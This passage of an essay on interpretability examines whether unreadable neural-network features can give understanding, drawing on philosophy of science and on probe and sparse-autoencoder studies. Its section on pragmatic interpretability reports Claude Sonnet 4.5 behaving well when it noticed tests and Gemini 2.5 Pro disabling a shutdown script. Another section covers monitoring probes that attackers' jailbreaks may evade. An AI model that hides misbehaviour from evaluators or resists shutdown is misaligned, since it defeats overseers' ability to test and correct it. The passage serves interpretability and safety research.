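Suppose the hospital latent predicts which patients return and reappears in every retrained dictionary, and removing it makes the network's estimates worse, but it still has no description. Understanding it could mean understanding why the network gives a patient a high estimate, or why patients come back. Interpretability researchers mostly care about the first question, while philosophers who write about neural networks in science mostly care about the second. These philosophers also write about whole models and theories, so applying their arguments to a single latent goes beyond what they claim.

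### Understanding as a skill

The philosopher Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, explains that de Regt counts a theory as intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, if a theory treats a neuron in the visual system as adding up the light in one region, anyone can see that more light there will produce a stronger response. De Regt and his colleague Dieks would not call an oracle that makes perfect predictions a scientific theory, because nobody can grasp how it arrives at them.

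If a doctor has to run the network to find out whether a new note will activate the hospital latent, the latent is an oracle for that doctor. But the test does not require anyone to put the feature into words. Nurses who have learned from examples to sort the notes can pass it, because they can predict when the latent will activate without calculating anything.

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, considers a similar case, in which a scientist runs a network so often that she can anticipate its output. He grants her some understanding of the subject as a whole, because such understanding can consist in grasping how its parts are connected, even if only by correlation. He denies that she understands why any particular thing happens, because she has no explanation to base her inferences on. Likewise, the nurses may know that notes like this one tend to belong to patients who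 return, but they can't say why this patient will.

By De Regt's test, a theory may also be intelligible to people with one training and not to others. Hooker and Hooker (2018), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, imagine that Newton had a learning algorithm and astronomical data but could not work out the law of gravity. If he compared the algorithm's internal states for different planets and moons, he would probably find numerical relationships that took hundreds of pages to print. He could do nothing with them, but a Martian might be comfortable using them. Hooker and Hooker ask whether the Martian would have an interpretable model, and they leave the question open. De Regt can say that the model is intelligible to Martians but not to us. On that view, someone may one day find the hospital latent intelligible, but that does not help doctors today.

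### Accurate models that nobody understands

Chirimuuta argues that in parts of neuroscience, scientists have to choose between predicting well and understanding. One of her cases is the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Engineers who build robotic limbs for paralysed people need to infer intended movements from the activity of its neurons. For nearly three decades they could use a simple method that gives each neuron a preferred direction and adds up the directions, weighted by how strongly each neuron fires. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires at 40 and one that prefers "left" fires at 10, the predicted movement is down and about 14° to the left.

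This method wrongly assumes that the preferred directions are spread evenly and that a typical neuron's firing follows a neat curve as the direction changes. Recurrent neural networks, which make neither assumption, cope better with day-to-day changes in the neurons and let users reach targets faster. But the engineers cannot describe in general terms how such a network relates firing to movement. Chirimuuta finds the same pattern in vision research. A network trained on neurons' responses to random flickering dots also predicted their responses to natural scenes fairly well, which the simpler models could not do.

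She gives four reasons why people understand the older models better: people can draw them as circuits, the models' assumptions about the brain are explicit, their output is roughly proportional to their input, and scientists know the function they compute. The networks predict better because they closely approximate the complicated function that the neurons compute, and for the same reason they lack those four advantages.

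Chirimuuta argues that even if researchers learn to extract the function from the network, the equation would have so many interacting terms that people still could not see how changing one would affect the result. Similarly, a doctor who had the full three-hundred-clause description of the hospital latent could not use it to anticipate the latent.

Another objection is that a false model cannot give understanding, but Chirimuuta accepts that understanding often requires simplification and even distortion, because an exact copy of the brain would be as hard to understand as the brain. On this view, doctors could understand the latent through a rough label such as "frail patients", even if the label is wrong in many cases. But simple labels can mislead, as the song label for BERT's neuron 221 did when it failed on other text. Engineers could keep using the false model of the motor cortex partly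 because other researchers had worked out when its errors mattered. A rough label for a latent needs the same kind of testing before anyone relies on it.

Chirimuuta expects the trade-off where simple functions describe a system badly and scientists want predictions outside the laboratory, as is often the case in medicine, but she doesn't claim that it holds everywhere.

### A weak link to the world

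Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that when scientists fail to understand a phenomenon through a network, it is mostly because they lack evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than because the model is opaque. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty.

She starts with a model that everyone can follow. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two types of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other type. The board ended up segregated, although a coin could stay where it was with only 30% of its neighbours like itself. The model showed how segregation could arise from mild preferences. It could not show why real cities are segregated until researchers found some evidence, many years later, that such preferences influence where people move. Knowing more about the model itself, such as its programming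 language, would not have helped explain real cities.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

| Network | Evidence linking it to the world | What people can understand with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies skin cancer from photographs | Strong, since doctors already know that a mole's appearance indicates cancer | Why a doctor should examine a particular mole |
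| Deep Patient, which predicts 78 medical problems from health records | Mixed | That records alone can predict disease, and which patterns to investigate |
| Guesses sexual orientation from dating photographs | Weak, since it partly tracks grooming and photo conventions | Almost nothing about the origins of sexual orientation |

Because the opacity is the same in each case, Sullivan concludes that the link makes the difference. Deep Patient also shows that a good predictor can have a weak link. It had trouble predicting diabetes without complications, and its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. She takes this to suggest that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, not just the diseases.

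For the hospital latent, Sullivan would advise researchers to look for evidence about patients instead of studying the network's weights, but it is hard to know what evidence to look for. Researchers could test Schelling's model because they knew that his rule represented a preference about neighbours. They have no candidate cause for the latent, so they can confirm that it correlates with patients returning but not that it tracks illness.

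Sullivan accepts that people can understand very little from a model if they know only its inputs and outputs. In later work, she adds that they need to know the higher-level features a model relies on, not its inner details. If those features are unreadable, scientists lack the knowledge that, by her own account, matters. She also argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022) that people need more transparency about a model when mistakes have worse consequences, as they would in a hospital.

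### What an explanation would require

Beisbart replies that a strong link is not enough. Researchers might have excellent evidence that a network tracks the right correlations and still have no explanation of anything it predicts. Combining several philosophical accounts, he lists what people need in order to understand why something is the case. For a patient who returns, the hospital latent meets few of his conditions:

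| Condition | What it requires | The hospital latent |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | An argument that includes something like a law, a cause or a mechanism, and nothing irrelevant | Nobody knows whether it provides one |
| Correctness | The explanation is true, or at least fits the important data | Nobody can check an explanation that nobody has stated |
| Acceptance | People believe the explanation or accept it in some weaker way | Doctors can accept only that some explanation exists |
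| Abilities | People can draw conclusions from the explanation, including about slightly different cases | Doctors can rerun the network on altered notes, but have no explanation to reason from |
| Justification | People have good reasons to accept the explanation | The latent's record supports its predictions, not any particular explanation |

Doctors can say at most that the note is accurate, that the network correctly maps notes to outcomes, and that the patient will therefore probably return. This argument is valid, but it includes nothing about the patient that would bring her back. Beisbart compares accepting a hidden explanation to trusting that Berta knows where the party is when you don't know yourself.

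An experiment described in The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* suggests that a network can predict well without having found the right explanation. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to infer the gravitational forces, the laws it implied were nonsense and differed depending on which part of the data they examined.

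Beisbart describes another network, trained by Lemos and colleagues on the orbits of the solar system, that did appear to contain Newton's law of gravitation. They recovered the law from the network's internal values. However, they had built in Newton's second and third laws and arranged the network so that certain parts had to represent forces between pairs of bodies, which Beisbart calls "explanation in, explanation out". The abstract *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022) describes a related problem, which is that translating a model's output into scientific concepts may require theoretical assumptions about the subject the model is supposed to reveal. An unreadable latent is hard to translate because those assumptions may not exist yet.

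Beisbart leaves open that predictive success alone could one day be good evidence of an explanation. If a network predicted correctly across an extremely broad range of cases, it would be hard to see how it could do so without tracking laws or causes. He thinks present networks apply too narrowly for this argument, since correlations may be enough for a single task. The hospital latent predicts one outcome, so its success is weak evidence that it tracks a cause.

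He also accepts that people can use a network they don't understand to find part of an explanation. Knüsel and Baumberger ran a machine-learning model of the climate with and without the warming influence of human activity. The model reproduced the observed rise in temperature only when they included that influence, which suggests that human activity is at least part of the cause. The method works only if the input being changed isn't a proxy for another cause that the model omits. Doctors could similarly change one detail of a discharge note at a time and see when the latent responds. They might find a relevant factor this way, but only if they had already thought to test it.

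### Does the latent represent anything?

Kieval raises a more basic doubt in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*. Scientists usually learn from a model by treating its parts as standing for parts of the world. In Schelling's model, for example, a coin stands for a person and an empty square for a free house. Kieval argues that scientists who apply a standard, general-purpose network to their data don't do this, and only infer from the model's answer that the world is that way.

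Kieval argues that probes and interventions on activations have the wrong target to supply the missing interpretation. They can show that a network uses information about illness, which helps explain the network, but this does not automatically give scientists a model for reasoning about patients.

The Boltz-1 latents whose descriptions matched independent annotations partly address Kieval's doubt. Checking descriptions against annotations could become an accepted way to determine what the parts of a network represent. But it works only for latents that someone can describe, so the doubt remains for the hospital latent.

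Other philosophers have a less demanding idea of representation. Mauricio Suárez ties it to the practice of drawing conclusions about one thing from another, without requiring any further relation between the two. Kieval thinks this view could be stretched to cover any network that makes useful predictions, but that "representation" would then mean very little.

His own solution is to look at how scientists designed the network. AlphaFold2's designers required its estimates of the distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality, which says that going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B. Such constraints give scientists some reason to think that the network has learned real structure, even if they can't say what each part represents. They would have less reason to trust an unreadable latent in a general-purpose network. But scientists can learn little about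 a single latent from a constraint on the whole network. The triangle inequality rules out impossible shapes for a protein, for example, but a biologist can't use it to work out whether a given latent tracks folding or a quirk of the training data.

### What interpretability researchers mean by understanding

Interpretability researchers have easier standards to meet because they want to explain the network. Sharkey and colleagues, for example, ask only that knowledge of a network's mechanisms help people predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals. Researchers can make such predictions without knowing what the hospital latent stands for if they know that removing it lowers the estimate by ten points and know which later parts of the network pass on its effect.

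Chirimuuta mentions neuroscientists who similarly propose to define understanding as the ability to predict and control. She rejects this because it erases the difference between an oracle and a theory. Sharkey and colleagues mostly avoid this problem, since they require knowledge of mechanisms and an oracle provides none. But their definition still allows a lot of ignorance. Someone could predict every effect of the latent on the network and still be surprised when another ward adopts the template.

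In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose a definition based on explanation. They require explanations to be about the network itself, describe what really happens inside it, trace causes step by step, and be falsifiable by experiment. "When this latent is active, the estimate rises by ten points" could be part of such an explanation. Anyone can test it by changing the latent, and it contains no claim about what the latent represents.

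Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. Beisbart holds that scientists usually don't know whether a network contains an explanation of the phenomenon it predicts. The two claims are compatible, because people could fully explain a network's internal mechanism and find that it exploits a ward's template and explains nothing about illness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if a conjecture they call explanatory optimism is true. A latent that stayed unreadable after a thorough search would be some evidence against that conjecture.

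### Explanations for algorithms

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, want explanations that an algorithm can find and use without a person having to read them. They judge an explanation by what it allows the algorithm to do. They hope to use such explanations to detect anomalies. An algorithm would explain why a network behaves well on familiar inputs, then check whether the same explanation covers its behaviour on a new one. If the hospital network gave a high estimate for a new reason, the algorithm could raise an alarm, even if nobody could describe the new reason or the usual one.

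The programme starts from a kind of reasoning that Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) describe in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. If people know the probabilities of two events but nothing about how the events are related, they can estimate the chance of both happening by multiplying the probabilities. They revise the estimate if they notice a connection.

A hypothetical network reads three dice. Latent A is active when the first two dice add up to at least 11, and latent B when the last two do. Each is active on 3 of the 36 possible rolls of its two dice, or 1/12 of the time. If we presume that A and B are independent, both are active 1/12 × 1/12 = 1/144 of the time, or about 0.7%.

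But both latents use the middle die. An algorithm that notices this can correct the estimate:

- If the middle die shows 6, each of the others has to show 5 or 6, so both latents are active with a chance of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.
- If it shows 5, each of the others has to show 6, so the chance is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36.
- If it shows anything lower, neither latent can be active.

The corrected chance is 1/6 × 1/9 + 1/6 × 1/36 = 5/216, or 2.3%, more than three times the first estimate. The algorithm requires information about how the latents depend on the dice, but not a name for either latent.

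In larger problems, new considerations can move the estimate both up and down. For example, about 7.2% of numbers near one million are prime, so presuming independence gives a 0.52% chance that a number and the number two above it are both prime. The two numbers are always both odd or both even, and accounting for this doubles the estimate to 1.05%. Accounting for divisibility by 3 then lowers it to 0.79%. Unlike these estimates, a valid proof stays valid whatever else people learn.

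Christiano and colleagues call an algorithm that makes such estimates a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity and a list of arguments about that quantity, and returns a best guess of its value. The hard part is designing an estimator that uses good arguments without letting bad or one-sided ones distort its estimate. Christiano and colleagues list properties that a sensible estimator should have, but no estimator they know of has all of them.

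Even a perfect estimator would not give people understanding by Beisbart's standard. He considers a scientist who lets a computer make all the inferences, and concludes that only the scientist and the computer together could be said to understand. ARC's researchers can accept this, because they want a reliable check on a network rather than insight for a person. Whether such a check is enough depends on the practical tasks people need it for.

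### Estimating rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024) tested a practical version of the idea in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. A developer may want to know how often a model will produce a certain harmful output. If the model produces it once in a hundred million inputs, running the model on a million random inputs will probably not reveal it.

They used small language models with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of input. For each kind of input, they measured the true rates at which the model produces tokens, using about 4.3 billion runs, and chose tokens that it produces between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

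Importance sampling methods search for inputs that lead to the rare output, then correct for how much more common the search made those inputs. If the search makes them 100,000 times as common as normal, and 1% of runs then produce the output, its true rate is 1% divided by 100,000, or one in ten million.

The other group of methods tries to extrapolate from the model's activations on ordinary inputs. One of them splits each final activation into two parts and assumes the parts are independent. It can then pair any first part with any second part, which turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Some of these may produce the rare output even if none of the real ones did.

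Both groups did better than plain random sampling, but importance sampling did best. The result was disappointing for ARC's approach, because importance sampling finds examples rather than explaining the model. Importance sampling is also least useful where the danger is greatest, since a search may never find the input that triggers a well-hidden behaviour. Wu and Hilton conclude that developers need new methods to get strong guarantees about a model's worst behaviour.

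### Does every surprising behaviour have an explanation?

ARC's programme also depends on the assumption that explanations exist. Neyman (2025) states a precise version of this assumption in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. He considers reversible circuits that turn one string of 3n bits into another. For a random circuit, some inputs that end in n zeros will almost certainly give outputs that also end in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving such an output, so we would expect about a thousand of them to do so.

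A circuit would be very unlikely to have no such cases unless something about its structure prevented them. Neyman conjectures that there is always such a reason and that a computer can check it. More exactly, some fast algorithm would accept every circuit of this kind when given the right short explanation, and would reject at least 99% of random circuits whatever explanation it was given. The conjecture does not require the explanation to make sense to people. Neyman does not prove it, and if it is false, some networks may behave in striking ways without any reason that an algorithm could verify.

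Even tiny trained networks have been difficult to explain. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The researchers count a network as understood if they can use its structure to estimate its accuracy at least as well as they could by running random tests with the same amount of computing. This standard does not mention readable features, so a list of labels for the neurons would meet it only if the labels improved the estimate.

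Hilton reports that the largest network his team more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. The team put substantial effort into a network with 432 parameters but did not fully understand it. Explanations are therefore still not easy to find even when humans don't need to be able to read them, and language models have billions of parameters.

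## When is it enough that a feature works?

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether people need to understand a feature that already works. Some judge a method by what it lets people do and accept that many features will stay unexplained. Others think a method nobody understands can fail without warning, and they still want to reverse-engineer networks completely.

### The pragmatic position

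Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why the company's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, moved from the second view to the first. The team now starts from a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, which it calls a North Star. It then chooses a proxy task, a stand-in for the goal that researchers can attempt on today's models. The team tries simple methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and develops new methods only when those fail.

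The team had been disappointed with progress on complete reverse engineering, including its own. SAEs still leave large errors, and networks often compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes interventions hard to interpret. The team suspects that networks have some clear structure that drives their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. It is willing to ignore the tail, or to put a limit on how much it can matter. This approach would have worked poorly for PolarBERT's direction head, because the latents that physicists could name hardly affected its estimates.

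The team's first example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at noticing tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Researchers led by Jack Lindsey took a direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations during the tests, which raised the rate to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method, although researchers had put great effort into them, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions.

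Nobody needed to know in detail how Claude recognises a test. But the 8% is informative only if the direction represents Claude's suspicion that it is being tested. If the direction was also related to good or bad behaviour, subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour that the audit set out to measure. Google DeepMind raises this possibility and considers it unlikely. Lindsey's team also found directions that stopped Claude from mentioning tests without making it more likely to attempt blackmail, so the team still had to decide which directions to trust. They could not use the rate of misbehaviour to decide, because that was what they wanted to measure.

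In another of the team's examples, the researchers understood a model's behaviour well enough to predict how to stop it, without looking inside the model or using any features. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a setting where it would shut down if it asked for the next problem too early. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it not to. The researchers read its written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown did, Gemini always complied.

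Proxy tasks can also test understanding directly. Researchers have trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged other investigators to find the goal. The test was imperfect because the investigators could search the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents.

### Probes against sparse autoencoders

Much of the evidence for trying simple methods first comes from tests that compared ordinary probes with SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, reported one in 2025. They trained probes on Gemma 2 to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They expected SAEs to help, reasoning that a probe limited to a few readable latents, such as ones for violence or danger, would have to use what makes a request harmful, while an ordinary probe might pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

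Harmful intent is harder to detect than harmful words. The researchers disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are text that people add to a prompt to get a model to comply. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words a harmful request contained. They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the training data.

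On these new prompts, the ordinary probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.9% of the time. A probe that used a single latent could not fit even the training data. Probes with about twenty latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap for single latents. Training an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation lowered its score on the new prompts by 4 to 5 percentage points, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

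Any single task could be a bad match for SAEs, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested them on 113 tasks, from judging whether a sentence is grammatical to recognising a basketball player's name. For each task, they picked up to 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on those.

They then asked whether a researcher who already has five ordinary methods would gain anything from adding SAE probes. The researcher picks whichever method does best on one part of the data and tests it on another. With plenty of data, the researcher would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and get slightly worse results on average than without SAE probes. They also tried as few as two training examples, very unequal classes, and randomly flipped labels, but SAE probes gave no meaningful advantage on average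 in any of these conditions. In eight tasks where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for instance because they were in another language, the SAE probes often did worse.

Earlier researchers had reported a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues could produce one too. SAE probes that used only a text's last token beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the researchers let the SAE probes use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, but fell to 8.7% when they gave ordinary probes a good way to use the whole text as well. Most of the advantage had come from comparing SAE probes with ordinary probes that couldn't use the whole text well.

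Smith and colleagues expect that companies could use ordinary probes to monitor AI systems with little extra computation, since the probes reuse activations the model already computes. But when harmful prompts are rare, a probe that scores 99.9% could still raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Such a probe might catch 99% of harmful prompts and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. If a million prompts arrive in a day and 100 are harmful, it flags 99 harmful prompts and about 10,000 harmless ones. It could still work as a first filter, with a slower check on whatever it flags. The test also used existing jailbreaks, while real attackers can keep changing theirs until one gets past the probe.

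SAEs do better in some of these comparisons. Google DeepMind mentions that Nguyen and colleagues found SAEs better for building classifiers that detect personal information, except when all the data were in English.

### What a probe has learned

A researcher names a probe before training it, so the name describes what the researcher was looking for, not necessarily what the probe detects. A successful probe may therefore seem more readable than it is. In an early version of their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe named "harmful intent" could have scored well by detecting questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison, and they concede that removing them probably helped the ordinary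 probe to win.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One latent separated the two quite well, with a score of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops. ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation. Finding the flaw therefore required someone to examine what the probe had learned, but it did not require an SAE.

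They found mistakes in the data the same way. One latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences in a well-known dataset that labels each sentence as grammatical or not. When the latent disagreed with the labels, it often looked right. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, the latent agreed with this vote much more often than an ordinary probe did. A feature can therefore be better than its score suggests, because the labels used to score it may be wrong.

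### Steering without reading

People might not need to know what activates a latent to steer with it, as long as boosting it changes the output in the right way. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared how readable their latents were with how well they steered. They measured readability with a detection test. To measure steering, they had a language model give each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the intended concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which a single low rating pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5 have an ordinary average of 1.5 but a harmonic mean of 1.

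The more readable of two SAEs was usually also better for steering, but the link was weak. The rank correlation was 0.30, so the readability and steering rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. The researchers then kept only latents that strongly changed the model's confidence about its next token. These latents steered far better, but the more readable SAEs no longer tended to be better for steering.

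These figures compare whole SAEs, so they do not show whether a readable latent steers better than an unreadable one in the same dictionary. The judge also needs a concept to look for, so a latent with no usable description could hardly score well on steering, however strongly and consistently it changed the output. The study is good evidence that more readable dictionaries aren't reliably better for steering, but it provides little evidence about features that nobody can describe.

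### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues think that critics have drawn too broad a conclusion from the failures of SAEs. In the tasks where SAEs do worse than other methods, people choose the concept beforehand, as when they want to detect basketball players or make a model flatter users less. SAEs do well when researchers use them to find unknown concepts, such as those that predict clicks on headlines or the party of a speaker in Congress, or those that a language model represents after it has written the first line of a poem. A probe cannot find these because it needs a concept to start from.

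Researchers at Google DeepMind came to a similar view. They found SAEs useful for discovering unexpected things, such as latents that seem to track whether a model knows facts about a person or place. They recommend collecting examples and using simpler methods once people know what they want to study.

Peng and colleagues attribute the poor results on known concepts partly to information lost in reconstruction, since an SAE cannot add information that was not in the activation. This explains why SAEs do worse on familiar data. It explains less well why they do worse on new data, where Smith and colleagues had hoped that losing some information would help by removing accidental patterns.

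Readable features matter more for discovery than for detection. An editor who learns that surprise predicts clicks can write more surprising headlines. If the editor knows only that latent 4,012 predicts clicks, they have to run the SAE on each draft. An accurate description also matters more when nobody knows the answer in advance. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, a latent identified things connected with Italy almost perfectly, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The team knew the task was about Italy, so they recognised that the label was wrong. Someone using the same latent to discover what predicts an unknown outcome might have wrongly concluded that scientists' names predict it.

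### When a proxy drifts from its goal

Progress on a proxy measure can be misleading. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers judged SAEs by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. The designs improved by this measure, but the researchers later concluded that they had learned little about whether SAEs could do anything useful. Kantamneni and Engels's team makes the same criticism in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*.

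Switching to a practical task reduces this risk but does not remove it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a test made up of such cases but miss a model that deceives people more carefully. The team advises researchers to keep asking how a method could do well on the proxy without serving the goal, and to replace the proxy when that happens.

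This advice is easier to follow when people can understand what a method relies on. Anyone who knows that the lie detector responds to open admissions can tell which lies it will miss. If the detector uses a feature people can't interpret, they can find out which lies it misses only by testing it on them, and they might not think to test a particular kind of lie until a model tells one.

A reader who commented on the essay objected on different grounds, arguing that the most important discoveries rarely come from people who first ask how their work will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team replies that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but that too many already do. It suggests exploring for about two weeks and then testing whether the new idea predicts anything. Lindsey's group explores more freely and mostly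 uses such tests at the end.

### The case for reading everything

A few days later, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended complete reverse engineering in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares pragmatic methods to finding a software fault by making the program print a few values at a time, which gives the programmer a little information from each attempt and may create a misleading picture. A debugger shows what the program is doing at every step, so the programmer may suddenly see that several assumptions were wrong.

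Gao thinks understanding why a method works matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, a model might behave well because it is safe or because it is hiding its intentions. He also expects future AI to differ greatly from present models. People who know only that a safety method seems to work will get no warning before it fails. If they know why it works, they can better judge whether it will still work, or at least notice when it is about to fail.

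His main evidence comes from Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the model is less able to spread a concept across many neurons. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task when they fixed everything else at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

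One task was to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark. The circuit for this has only nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has occurred, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the model uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and the second to determine which mark to copy.

Another task was to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model marks each opening bracket, averages these marks over the whole text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the cut-off is 0.15. A simplified version of the circuit would then behave like this:

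| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket, correct |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets, correct |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One bracket, wrong |
| Simple list after a stray opening bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets, wrong |

Gao and colleagues worked out the circuit, used it to predict the last two mistakes, and then confirmed that the real model makes them. Making the list longer also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. A high score on short lists would not have revealed the problem. This is the best evidence in the debate that examining a network's internals can show where it will fail before anyone has collected examples of the failure.

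The method is far from ready for large models. Training a model this way takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as training an ordinary model of the same ability, and the researchers do not expect anyone to build a leading model with it. They fully worked through circuits for only three tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. A follow-up from July 2026 is more encouraging about the rest of such models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained one at a time, unlike the weights of ordinary models.

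Sparse training also changes which features a network forms, so it does not reveal what an unreadable feature in an existing network stands for. Gao and colleagues tried to solve this by training a sparse model together with an ordinary one and learning translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. Doing the same with a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues also accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description fits.

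In a comment on Gao's essay, one reader argued that full understanding is impossible because AI systems absorb more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. The reader added that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network, and did not see why the ambitious approach should count as different if it aims only for better evidence than pragmatic methods provide. Another reader defended the ambitious approach, arguing that acting on an internal signal gives models an incentive to hide it and that a deeper understanding may be harder to evade.

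Gao admits that complete understanding may be impossible, but he thinks researchers can measure progress towards it. One test, which Paulo and Belrose had also tried, replaces activations with values predicted from descriptions. He reports that on the strictest tests researchers have devised, every existing method scores exactly zero.

### What reading a feature adds

A medical study from the 1990s shows that people can learn things from reading a model that they could not learn from its score. Researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a second model, made of readable rules and trained on the same records, included a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

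This was true of the patients in the records. Doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have taken away the treatment that made the prediction true.

The neural network had probably learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns they did not know about, so they chose a less accurate model that they could read. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a readable model that was more accurate. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too had received faster care.

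More testing on the same kind of records would not have exposed the problem, because asthma did predict survival in them. The records contained too few asthma patients who had not received intensive care. Doctors could fill this gap from their own knowledge, but only because the rule named asthma. If the network had instead used an unreadable latent that was active mostly on asthma patients, the doctors would not have seen anything to object to.

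In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used readable latents in a similar way to repair a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies. In its training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it could succeed by detecting gender. The researchers found the SAE latents that influenced its answers, and a person read them and removed those that were unrelated to profession. The classifier then did better on biographies in which gender did not predict profession.

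*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeats this experiment without a human judge. An automatic procedure removes up to 200 of the latents that contribute most to detecting gender, but finding them requires a balanced set of biographies that includes female professors and male nurses. The person in the original experiment did not need such a set, because people already know that gender doesn't make someone a nurse. In both the asthma case and this one, reading a feature let people use knowledge that was missing from the data.

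An unreadable latent in such a classifier may be a proxy for gender or may carry real information about the profession, so either keeping or removing it could be a mistake. Determining which it is would take balanced data or some other test.

A readable label is not enough either. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their labels were to a task, then kept only the top one. This raised the score on altered test prompts by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, but most of the loss from altering the prompts remained. The first task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the top latent was labeled "mentions of living rooms". It scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French, because it responded to the English words, a limitation that was not evident from its label.

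### What different uses demand

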